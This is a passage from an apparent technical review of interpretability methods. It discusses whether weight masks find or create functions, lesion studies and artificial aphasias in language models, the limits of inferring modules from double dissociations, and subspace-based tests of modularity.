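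A weight mask either keeps each connection's weight or sets it to zero. This is a special case of the selection in *Slot Machines* (2021), where each connection has a few fixed random values and training only chooses among them. A network trained this way reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

### Why selection can replace training

A network with *N* weights has 2^*N* subsets of weights, since each weight can be kept or removed. With 20 weights, there are more than a million subsets. Suppose four neurons carry the same signal *x* to another neuron through the random weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. Together they deliver 0.1*x*. If the task requires 0.5*x*, no single weight supplies it, but keeping only the first two gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The 16 subsets of these four weights produce 14 different sums between −1.1 and 1.2, and any target in that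 range lies within 0.15 of one of them.

Ramanujan and colleagues make the same argument about whole networks. Let *q* be the tiny probability that a given random subnetwork is close enough to a good trained network to match its accuracy. If there are *S* subnetworks, the probability that none of them is good enough is about

(1 − *q*)^*S*.

Suppose *q* is one in a million. With 20 weights, *S* is 2^20 and the probability of finding nothing is about 35%. With 25 weights, it falls to about 3 in 10^15. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, so it explains the result but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't show how to find the good subnetwork, which is what the scores are used for.

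Their experiments fit the argument. Masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible subsets. A network of ten weights, for instance, has 252 subsets of five weights but only ten subsets of one. On CIFAR-10, starting from a wider network, which gave the search more weights to choose from, improved accuracy even when the mask kept the same number of weights.

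The risk that a mask creates a function instead of finding one is therefore greatest when the network is large and the target task is easy. The feedforward network in the addition experiments had at least 12 million weights, compared with 266,000 in the random network that learned MNIST from a mask. This difference in size doesn't show that the addition mask created its function, because exact arithmetic may be much harder to assemble from random weights than digit recognition.

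### Checks on trained networks

Csordás and colleagues knew of the results on random weights but gave three reasons to expect less trouble in their own experiments. First, training has tuned a network's parts to its task, which probably leaves fewer subnetworks that do something radically different. Second, the network can already do the target tasks, so keeping the existing mechanism should be the easiest way to do well. Third, masks over random weights had performed worse on harder tasks.

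The ImageNet results weaken the last reason. The argument about existing mechanisms is plausible, but Wei and colleagues' masked speech model, which outperformed the full model, is an exception.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether mask training gives consistent results. They trained ten simple image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and chose ten random pairs of classes for each. For every pair, they trained two masks with different random draws. The two masks had an average overlap (IoU) of 93%. Masks placed at random would overlap that much only if each kept about 96.5% of the weights, and the researchers had used pairs of classes to make the masks as sparse as possible.

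This shows that a mask is not mostly an accident of the random draws, but it could still create a function rather than find one. Both masks start from the same probabilities and search the same frozen weights with the same objective, so they could converge on the same newly assembled function. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the 93% comes from the procedure itself.

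A more direct test applied a finished mask to only about half of the layers. If the mask had created a new function, the masked early layers would presumably pass on signals in a form the unmasked later layers couldn't use. If it had kept the original mechanism, the masked and unmasked layers should still work together. In a masked random network, the unmasked half would contribute nothing useful.

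Csordás and colleagues tried this on transformers, LSTMs, feedforward networks and convolutional networks, masking either the early or the late half. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except one, when they masked the early layers of a feedforward network that had 2,000 neurons per layer and had learned the two separate sums. A version with 800 neurons per layer did not have this problem.

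They suggest that the large network adds up the results of several alternative pathways, and that masking the early layers cuts some of those pathways in half. That is possible, but we would also expect a mask to create a new function in a large network with many spare weights. The exception matters because some of the main evidence for two separate adders came from a feedforward network of this width. The LSTM passed the test and gave the clearer result.

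The test has two limits. A mask that removes few weights will pass whatever the remaining weights do. Csordás and colleagues also give chance performance on the two sums as 1 in 10,000, so an answer apparently counts as correct only if both sums are right. This suggests they tested masks for the whole task, so we don't know how well a mask for a single sum would do.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

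In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues tested the objection by repeating their mask training on ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks with random weights. The masks again produced subnetworks that did better on the target subtask than on the other one. For ResNet50, the subnetworks from trained and random networks did not differ significantly in this respect for any of the six task-subtask combinations. In those experiments, testing a subnetwork on its own therefore gave no good evidence that training the network had produced a mechanism for the subtask.

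Removing the subnetwork was more informative. In the random ResNet50 networks, removal left accuracy at chance on both subtasks. The trained networks differed significantly from this in three of the six combinations. They did not differ significantly for either subtask of "inside and contact" or for "number" in the number-and-contact task, and in these three cases removal also had no significant selective effect in the trained networks.

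For BERT-Small, the effects of removal differed between trained and random networks on all four subtasks, even the verb subtask, where removal had no significant selective effect in the trained model. In the random models, removal often damaged the other subtask more than the target, which is the opposite of what would be expected from a module. A trained model can therefore differ from a random one without showing any modularity, so researchers need to check the direction of the effect as well as the difference.

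The comparison also somewhat favors the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the most selective damage in each trained network, then reused those settings on the random ones. A separate search for each random network would have been fairer. The sizes of the weights may matter too. When Ramanujan and colleagues drew random weights from a normal distribution instead of giving them all the same size, the accuracy of the masked Wide ResNet-50 fell from 73.3% to about 68%. A better control might shuffle the trained weights within each layer, as Filan and colleagues did for clustering, which would keep the weights' sizes but destroy what the network has learned.

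A mask can create a function by combining features the network learned for another task, and even a perfect random control would miss this. Suppose a network learns to detect wheels and wings so that it can tell cars from airplanes. A mask might combine these detectors to answer a new question, such as whether a picture shows any vehicle. A random network would do badly because it lacks the detectors, but the trained network may never have computed the answer either. Better performance than a random network therefore shows that the mask uses something the network learned, but not that the network learned the target function.

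Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on spare weights. They pruned weights that the compound task didn't need from the ResNet50 networks trained on number and contact, then repeated the search for subtasks in what was left. The results closely resembled the originals, so the apparent mechanisms probably didn't come from spare weights, at least on this task.

### More than one subnetwork for the same function

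The four weights above also show that different subnetworks can produce the same output. Keeping 0.9 and −0.4 gives 0.5, but so does keeping 0.9, 0.3 and −0.7. The two subnetworks share only one weight and have an IoU of 0.25. A penalty on size would favor the pair, so repeated mask training might return it every time. That consistency would come from the penalty, and it wouldn't show that the network uses the pair rather than the three-weight subnetwork.

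The two subnetworks also cannot both be at work side by side, because together they include all four weights, whose sum is 0.1. Little overlap between two masks for a function therefore does not show that the network has two copies of that function. It may have real copies, like the two adders, or there may be several ways to assemble the same output from its weights. The "number" masks in ResNet50, which varied widely from one run to the next, could have arisen either way.

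The usual test for redundant copies, which removes each subnetwork separately and then both together, helps to distinguish these cases. Researchers can also compare the subnetwork's activations with the full network's on the same inputs. In the example, the next neuron receives 0.5*x* from the subnetwork but 0.1*x* from the full network, so the mask has changed the computation at that point.

The objection also applies partly to removal tests, because a network has as many sets of weights to delete as to keep. If a method searches for a set whose deletion ruins one task and spares another, as DiscoGP and the masks for factual recall do in different ways, it may find weights that the first task relies on only incidentally. The damage is more convincing when it appears on inputs and tasks that the search didn't use.

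The result can also depend on how a researcher removes the weights. Setting a weight to zero deletes its contribution and tends to weaken the total signal to the next layer. If a neuron adds up many independent random contributions of similar size, deleting three quarters of them halves the typical size of the sum. The biases in later layers don't shrink to match, so a surviving mechanism may fail because its input is too weak.

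Zhou and colleagues compensated for the removed weights by multiplying each layer's remaining weights by the ratio of its total number of weights to the number kept. For their deepest network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 65.3% to 76.3%. Some of the gain may have come from the mask being easier to train, and a correction that works for random weights may not work for trained ones. Still, the result is a reason to check whether a network that fails after weights are removed also fails when the remaining signals have their usual strength. The choice of replacement value also matters, as it did for the string-editing circuits.

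### Networks with a known answer

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows which weights perform the function. Researchers can avoid this by putting a known mechanism into a network and checking whether the method recovers it.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether their method could detect shared weights at all. In the double-addition network, they copied the input and output weights for one pair of numbers to the other. The hidden layers then received identical signals for both pairs, so the correct result was complete sharing of the hidden weights. The masks for the two sums shared almost all of their hidden weights, whereas they had shared few in the unedited network.

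This is good evidence that the low sharing in the original experiment wasn't produced by a method that always separates functions. But the test is an easy case, because once the signals are identical, the two masks solve the same problem in the hidden layers, which resembles training one mask twice. It doesn't show that the method can detect a shared adder that receives its two pairs of numbers in different forms, or two functions that share only half of their weights.

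Networks compiled from programs provide a stricter test because the correct neurons are known in advance, and the masks in *Circuit Compositions* passed it. But these networks are easier cases than trained ones, since a network compiled from a short program probably contains few redundant pathways or unrelated skills. A harder test would be to place two copies of a known mechanism in different parts of a large network that performs many tasks.

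Such a test needs two scores, one for how much of the planted mechanism the mask keeps and one for how much of the mask belongs to the mechanism. If the mechanism has 100 weights and the mask keeps 150 weights, 90 of them from the mechanism, the scores are 90% and 60%. This mask and one that kept exactly the mechanism's 100 weights could both have perfect accuracy on the target task, so accuracy may not distinguish them.

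### Controls for a claim about a subnetwork

For a claim that a particular subnetwork performs function X in a trained network, the following controls cover the main alternatives.

| Control | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Train the same kind of mask after shuffling the weights in each layer, with an equally thorough search for settings | The masked network does much worse on X |
| Train several masks with different random draws | They overlap far more than random masks of the same size |
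| Mask only the early layers, then only the late layers | The network can still perform X |
| Compare internal activations with those of the full network | They agree on new inputs that require X |
| Remove the subnetwork, and separately remove random sets of the same size from the same layers | Only the subnetwork's removal ruins X while sparing other functions |
| Look for another subnetwork that performs X, then remove both | The search finds no working copy elsewhere |
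| Repeat the removal with other replacement values and with rescaled signals | The pattern of damage stays the same |
| Apply the method to a similar network with a planted mechanism | The mask recovers most of the mechanism and little else |

A failed removal test does not always refute the claim, because redundant copies and shared input layers can both make the test misleading. In either case, the researcher can narrow the claim to match the result, for example by saying that the subnetwork is one of several that can perform X. But if a subnetwork passes only the test of performing X on its own, the evidence supports only the claim that pruning can turn this network into one that performs X.

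## Damaging parts of a network to learn what they do

Brain damage sometimes takes away one ability and spares others, and neuropsychologists have long used such cases to infer what parts of the brain do. Researchers can study neural networks the same way, with the advantage that they can choose which parts to damage. In 1991, for example, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network and reproduced errors typical of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. Researchers in this tradition call an ablation a lesion.

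In a lesion study, a researcher selects part of a network by a rule, such as taking the neurons most closely tied to verbs, then silences that part and tests several abilities. The researcher repeats the tests after silencing random parts of the same size. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), silencing the key neurons for a word class in the language model Llama-3 changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 59.2% for adjectives. Silencing random neurons changed it in only 4.5% and 4.1% of cases, so the number of neurons lost can't explain the damage. Checking whether the damage is specific to verbs requires silencing the verb neurons and testing other word classes.

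The random parts should also match the selected part in position. If the selected neurons are all in one critical layer and the random ones are spread over the network, the comparison mostly measures how important that layer is. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing the weights it lesions proportionally from every layer and type of component.

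### Selective neurons and neurons that matter

A neuron's selectivity doesn't predict the effect of removing it, because that effect also depends on how later layers use its activations. For example, if several neurons feed one output and each contributes its activation times its outgoing weight, removing a highly selective neuron has little effect when its outgoing weight is close to zero.

| Neuron | Activation on sentences | Activation on non-words | Outgoing weight | Change in output if removed (sentences) | Change in output if given its non-word activation |
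|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Removing neuron 3 does the most damage even though it isn't selective at all, while removing neuron 1, by far the most selective, hardly matters. In a deeper network, selectivity can be an even worse guide to the effect of removing a neuron, because other neurons may carry the same signal.

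AlKhamissi and colleagues used selectivity to look for a "language network" in language models. They borrowed a localizer from brain imaging, which contrasts two kinds of stimuli to find the regions that respond to one and not the other. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting those neurons to zero significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks. Han and colleagues report that the results were mixed when AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the approach to reasoning.

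Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a different explanation for the language result. Language models contain a few outlier neurons with activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Selecting neurons by large differences in activation will tend to pick out these outliers. Even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model, so zeroing them would harm language along with everything else. A random control doesn't rule this out, since a random set will seldom contain many outliers. A fairer control would use neurons with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

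*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares the effect of damaging localizer-selected units with the effect of damaging random units and the units least active during the task, in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. If the least active units matter as much as the selected ones, activity is a poor guide to function.

Most recent studies select neurons by their estimated effect instead. Attribution patching estimates how much a score *m*, such as the model's preference for the right answer, would change if a neuron took the activation it has on an altered version of the problem:

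estimated effect = (*z*′ − *z*) × (slope of *m* with respect to the neuron's activation),

where *z* is the neuron's activation on the original problem and *z*′ its activation on the altered one. This is the last column of the table, and it ranks neuron 2 above neuron 1. But neuron 3 scores zero, because its activation is the same on both inputs. Attribution patching therefore misses parts that a task needs but that don't distinguish one version of the problem from the other.

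### Language and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues tested whether language models separate the form of language from its uses. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five "formal" tasks, such as making verbs agree with subjects and forming plurals of invented words, and five "functional" tasks, such as tracking which object is in which box and recalling capital cities. For each task, they estimated the importance of every connection among the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks (neurons that process each position in the text separately). They then kept the fewest top-ranked connections that recovered 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from an altered input.

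This keeps a part instead of removing it, so it tests sufficiency. They scored a circuit *C* by its faithfulness,

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅),

where *m* is the full model's score, *m*_C the circuit's, and *m*_∅ the score when every connection carries altered activations. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

If one module handled linguistic form, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily. The median overlap (IoU) was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between one of each. The groups separated better when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between the groups, depending on the direction. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks in one group. Still, a typical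 formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, far too little for a general language module.

Han and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from lesions in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The selectivity of the damage varied between their four domains:

| Domain of the silenced neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
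|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

After lesions to language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason, while lesions to physical-reasoning neurons led them to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The pattern was similar whether Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with averages or zeros.

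The selection rule probably explains the language row, which is puzzling at first because a model has to read a reasoning problem before it can solve it. Han and colleagues chose neurons by comparing minimal pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are". Neurons that help the model read any sentence would behave much the same on both and, like neuron 3, would score near zero. The lesions therefore show that the neurons that determine grammatical choices are separate from those that determine answers to physical or social questions, but they don't show how much of the rest of the network the domains share.

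Tasks in the same domain might also use the same neurons just because they share vocabulary. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. This is good evidence that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the overlap, and their direct controls for prompt similarity support the same conclusion.

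The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Overlap within a group is about the same, at 0.15 for formal tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study and 12.9% within domains in Han and colleagues' study. Overlap between groups is 0.11 in the first study and only 3.0% in the second. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, whereas Han and colleagues selected a thousandth of the neurons. A small set of neurons chosen for their effect on one contrast leaves out most of what the model uses for every task. Even so, 3.0% is about 60 times the overlap expected between two random sets of that size, so the domains aren't entirely separate.

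### Artificial aphasias

Several groups have compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. This contrast is a famous example of inferring separate parts from selective deficits.

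In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one of a layer's seven weight matrices (four in attention and three in the feed-forward block). Another language model then checked more than 112,000 outputs for 21 symptoms adapted from a clinical test.

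Damage to the feed-forward matrices led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention mainly affected fluency and the forms of words. The contrast recurred in all three model families, but it was small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions. The distance between the two lists of symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when the lesion removed a whole matrix. Both kinds of damage produced much the same symptoms in slightly different proportions, which is far from a double dissociation. Lesions of equal severity also removed an equal share of each matrix, and feed-forward matrices are usually larger, so feed-forward lesions removed more weights. Roll and colleagues found that the contrast remained when they compared lesions with similar numbers of symptoms, so size probably does not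 explain all of it.

Lesions to early layers had the largest effect, and lesions beyond about 70% of the way through a model had almost none. But Han and colleagues found that the neurons for the domains they studied were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Both results make sense if early layers do work that every task needs and later layers do more specialized work, since damage to early layers would then disrupt almost any output.

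The damaged models didn't closely resemble patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the patients' texts, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' outputs and 45.2% of the patients' texts. In a subset that speech therapists had annotated, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo, an ordinary dense model, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router activates eight of them for each word or word fragment. To choose what to damage, they trained copies of each model on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. At every training step, they multiplied each weight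 by its gradient and added up the absolute values for each expert in OLMoE or each group of feed-forward neurons in OLMo. They then destroyed the 0.5 to 2% of units with the highest totals, at most about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage with text versions of a standard clinical test, scored from 0 to 100, on which anything below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored 93.97 to 94.82, so even a slight decline would put them below the cutoff. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing similar damage, but in OLMoE the Wernicke lesions did more. The researchers take this as a sign that OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, separates the two functions better.

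The clinical score is a poor basis for that conclusion because it combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming in one number. Comparing how much two lesions lower it doesn't show whether they harm the same abilities. Showing a double dissociation would require a separate score for each ability. The selection rule also favors units with large weights and gradients, which may be important for language of any kind. Units chosen by the same rule, but using the speech of healthy people, would therefore be a better control than random units.

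*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for lesions that produce a particular type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, types of aphasia and machine-made gibberish. They silenced each attention head alone and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier assigned the resulting story to the target type. They then silenced heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier's probability for the target type passed 0.5, and restored every head that didn't need to be silenced. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, storytelling task and target type.

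In the same model and task, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. If removing a head made a story more Broca-like, it usually made the story more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. When the lesioned models received other prompts, their language remained impaired, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the target type of aphasia.

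A search over many sets of heads can therefore find a set that produces a chosen symptom on one prompt, much as mask training can assemble a function from random weights. The failure on other prompts is good evidence that these heads don't make up a module for grammar or for meaning. They matter for language in general, and the type of breakdown depended on the prompt used in the search.

### How the size of the part affects the answer

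| Study | Part | Amount | Evidence of separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Neurons | 0.1% | Strong for four domains |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components | Generally under 5%, kept | Weak overlap within groups, some separation in performance |
| Roll and colleagues | Weights in one matrix of one layer | 25–100% of the matrix | Small differences in the mixture of symptoms |
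| Wang and colleagues | Experts or groups of neurons | 0.5–2% | More damage than random lesions, but only one overall score |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Attention heads | As many as the search required | Little, since lesions overlap and their types don't carry over |

The smallest units show the clearest separation. Li and Subramani compared whole blocks with individual neurons in the same models, and their results also suggest this. However, small units don't guarantee separation. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis on the individual entries of each component's output, and these circuits also had little in common, even for two formal tasks.

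The effect of a lesion also depends on how much is removed. Han and colleagues found a consistent pattern whether they took the top 0.05% of neurons or the top 5%, so the pattern is unlikely to result from a lucky choice of threshold. But a lesion can be too small to show anything. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once. Larger models probably have more redundancy, so if a small lesion causes no deficit, that is weak evidence that the damaged part does nothing. A lesion can also be so large that it ruins every ability, in which case it can't show which abilities depend on different parts.

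### From double dissociation to modules

Han and colleagues' results have the form of a double dissociation. *Commentary on Thomas*, a critique of the usual reasoning from such results to modules, describes it as an inference from performance on two categories chosen by the experimenter to separate modules that process them. The inference needs several premises:

1. Removing part M harms task A and spares task B, while removing part N harms B and spares A.
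2. The pattern is not a chance result of which neurons or weights the lesions happened to hit.
3. Each lesion takes away what its part contributed and leaves the rest of the network working as before.
4. A part whose removal spares a task contributes nothing to that task.
5. A part that contributes only to A performs A, as the researcher has defined it.

Together, these premises imply that M is a module for A and N is a module for B. An experiment directly shows only the pattern of damage, and each of the other premises can be false.

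Chance can produce an apparent double dissociation even in a network with no modules. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes this happening in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. The dissociations came from the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. Suppose random lesions lower accuracy on A and on B by 20 points on average, and the two losses are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the losses then has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Among 1,000 lesions, we would expect about 23 to harm A at least 28 points more than B, and another 23 to do the reverse. A researcher who reported one lesion from each group would appear to have found a double dissociation.

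Setting a group of neurons to zero can disrupt the rest of the network, which lesion experiments assume works as before. The neurons in the group are seldom all at zero in normal operation, so later layers may receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training, and break down for that reason. Roll and colleagues therefore describe their lesions as a stress test of a model's behavior, which may not reveal what a component normally does.

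The best-known counterexample to the premise that a part contributes nothing to a task its removal spares comes from *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995). The network learned to get from written words to their meanings. Its feed-forward connections carried information from the written word toward its meaning, and its recurrent connections fed activity back into the network. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly harmed abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete words. By the usual reasoning, this would imply separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but the network used both sets of connections for both.

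As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the network reads a word correctly if the word's total support is at least 0.7.

| | Feed-forward support | Recurrent support | Intact | Without feed-forward | Without recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete words | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2, correct | 0.8, correct | 0.4, wrong |
| Abstract words | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2, correct | 0.4, wrong | 0.8, correct |

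The double dissociation is perfect, even though each pathway supports both kinds of word. Testing whether either pathway is sufficient on its own wouldn't help, because keeping only one pathway is the same as removing the other.

Plaut's network does contain two separate pathways that work differently, and the double dissociation was evidence of that division. This limits what the counterexample proves. The error would be to name the pathways after the categories of words that the experimenter happened to compare.

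Such names can be badly misleading, as an experiment on a microprocessor shows. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip from an early video game system. They treated games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders as the chip's behaviors, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each game still started. According to Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some of the others stopped only one game.

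If disabling one transistor stops only one game and disabling another stops only a different game, the two results form a double dissociation. Unlike many results from networks, this one is exactly repeatable. But the chip's designers did not assign transistors to games. A "Donkey Kong transistor" might belong to a circuit for some basic operation that, among the games tested, only Donkey Kong needs in order to start. Jonas and Kording therefore called the causal relationship between transistor and game highly superficial.

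### Repairing the inference

The controls for a claim about a subnetwork also test two of the premises. Random lesions and tests on new tasks guard against chance results, and trying other replacement values for the lesioned units helps show whether the rest of the network still works normally. The neurons that Han and colleagues selected on one task also mattered for other tasks in its domain, but the aphasia lesions found by search lost their intended effect when the prompts changed.

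If a network can still do a task after a part is removed, researchers need harder versions of the task to test whether that part contributes to it. In the simplified reading network, suppose harder words need a total support of 1.0. The intact network still reads them all, but removing either pathway makes it fail on both kinds of word, which shows that both pathways help it read both kinds. A language model could stay accurate on easy problems despite a similar loss, so researchers should also look for smaller changes, such as a drop in the probability of the right answer.

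To identify a part's function, researchers need experiments that separate their category from other properties that go with it. One could train and test Plaut's network on abstract words with many semantic features and concrete words with few. If the impairment depends on the number of features, the recurrent connections are not a module for concrete words. For the chip, one could write a new game that uses the same basic operation as Donkey Kong and see whether the same damage also makes it fail. For the language models, one could present social problems in symbols, or arithmetic problems as stories about people's feelings, and test whether the impairment depends on the kind of reasoning or on how the problem is presented.

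Researchers can further guard against deciding what a part does only after seeing the results by using known facts about a network to predict how damage will affect it. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, did this with LLaVA, a model that names pictures but has no stage for assembling the sounds of words. They predicted that adding noise to its weights would make it fail on the same pictures as people with aphasia for errors of meaning, but not for errors that depend on sound. Across 175 pictures and 88 patients, six of eight types of response matched to some degree, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two types they expected not to match had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. The prediction was only partly blind, because earlier work had found that the model made unusually few errors of one of those two types. They had also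 made no firm prediction for two of the other six.

Nick Chater argues that double dissociation doesn't reliably reveal cognitive structure in general, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. The case for Han and colleagues' four domains has considerable merit, because the effects of damage carry over to new tasks and persist when the threshold and replacement value change. But calling a domain's neurons a module for social or physical reasoning would also require showing that the reasoning itself, rather than some other property of the problems, determines which neurons a model needs.

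## Looking for modules in subspaces instead of neurons

Lesion studies usually remove whole neurons, attention heads or experts, but a function may depend on a direction in a layer's activations that no single neuron carries. In the earlier example, neuron 1 carries *a* + *b* and neuron 2 carries *a* − *b*. One function uses their sum, 2*a*, and the other uses their difference, 2*b*. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Silencing neuron 1 changes their sum from 6 to 2 and their difference from 2 to −2, so both functions fail.

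Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each function its own coordinate:

*z*₁ = (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 = √2 *a*

*z*₂ = (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2 = −√2 *b*

Setting *z*₁ to zero and rotating back gives activations of 1 and −1. The sum is now 0, so the first function has lost its signal, but the difference is still 2, so the second function works as before.

A rotation is enough here because the two signals lie at right angles. Raising *a* raises both neurons equally, while raising *b* raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. If neuron 1 instead carried *a* + *b* and neuron 2 carried only *b*, the signals would be 45 degrees apart, and no rotation could give each its own coordinate, because rotated axes stay at right angles. A more general linear map could still separate them, with *z*₁ = neuron 1 − neuron 2 = *a* and *z*₂ = neuron 2 = *b*.

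### From reordering to general linear maps

Saha and colleagues turned these cases into a hierarchy of three kinds of map. The strictest only reorders the neurons, so it can separate two functions only if they use different neurons. The next allows any rotation, and the most permissive allows any invertible linear map that doesn't distort the activations too much. Each kind includes the stricter ones, so the strictest kind that separates two functions indicates how the network arranges them.

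The limit on distortion is necessary because an unlimited map can separate signals that are almost identical. If neuron 1 carried *a* + *b* and neuron 2 carried *a* + 1.01*b*, a map could recover *b* by multiplying their difference by 100, but this would also multiply any noise in the difference. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the map's condition number, the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least. A rotation leaves all lengths unchanged, so its condition number is 1.

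The map *Q* turns a layer's activations *h* into new coordinates, which they divide into three blocks:

*Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_rest].

The first block should serve function A, and the second should serve function B. The third holds everything else, since a layer normally serves more than two functions.

They trained the map in two ways. For recurrent networks with known tasks, they trained *Q* together with two linear readouts, one that had to solve task A from *z*_A alone and one that had to solve task B from *z*_B alone. This rewards each block for being sufficient for its own task but doesn't penalize it for also containing information about the other task, so the training doesn't guarantee selective damage.

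For image and language models, they used pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. To find a subspace for an image's content, for example, they paired each image with a picture of the same scene in a different artistic style. The training error for block A is the average over inputs *x* of

−log [exp(sim(*z*_A(*x*), *z*_A(*x*⁺))/*τ*) / Σ exp(sim(*z*_A(*x*), *z*_A(*x*⁻))/*τ*)],

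where *x*⁺ is the partner that shares property A, the sum runs over other inputs *x*⁻, "sim" measures similarity, and *τ* is a constant. The error is small when an input's partner is closer to it in block A than the other inputs are. Block B has the same error with the properties exchanged.

### An index of double dissociation

In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues tested the blocks by removal. At every time step they applied *Q*, set one block to zero, mapped the result back to neurons and let the network continue. They then combined four losses of accuracy into a double dissociation index:

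index = max(min(*S*₁, *S*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0).

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the losses on the two intended targets, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the losses on the tasks that should be spared. The index uses the weaker of the two intended effects and the worse of the two side effects, so one very selective removal can't compensate for an unselective one.

One of their experiments shows how it works. A network received noisy evidence about motion and color at the same time, and a context signal told it which to report. These are average accuracies over ten networks:

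| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

An index of 0.28 is about three quarters of the practical maximum. The network chooses between two answers, so its accuracy can fall by only about 37 points before it reaches the 50% expected from guessing. Index values from different tasks are therefore hard to compare without accounting for chance performance.

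In this experiment too, only a general linear map, the most permissive kind, worked. Reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every block size tested, from 2 to 50 of the 256 dimensions. With a general linear map, the index rose with block size and leveled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions.

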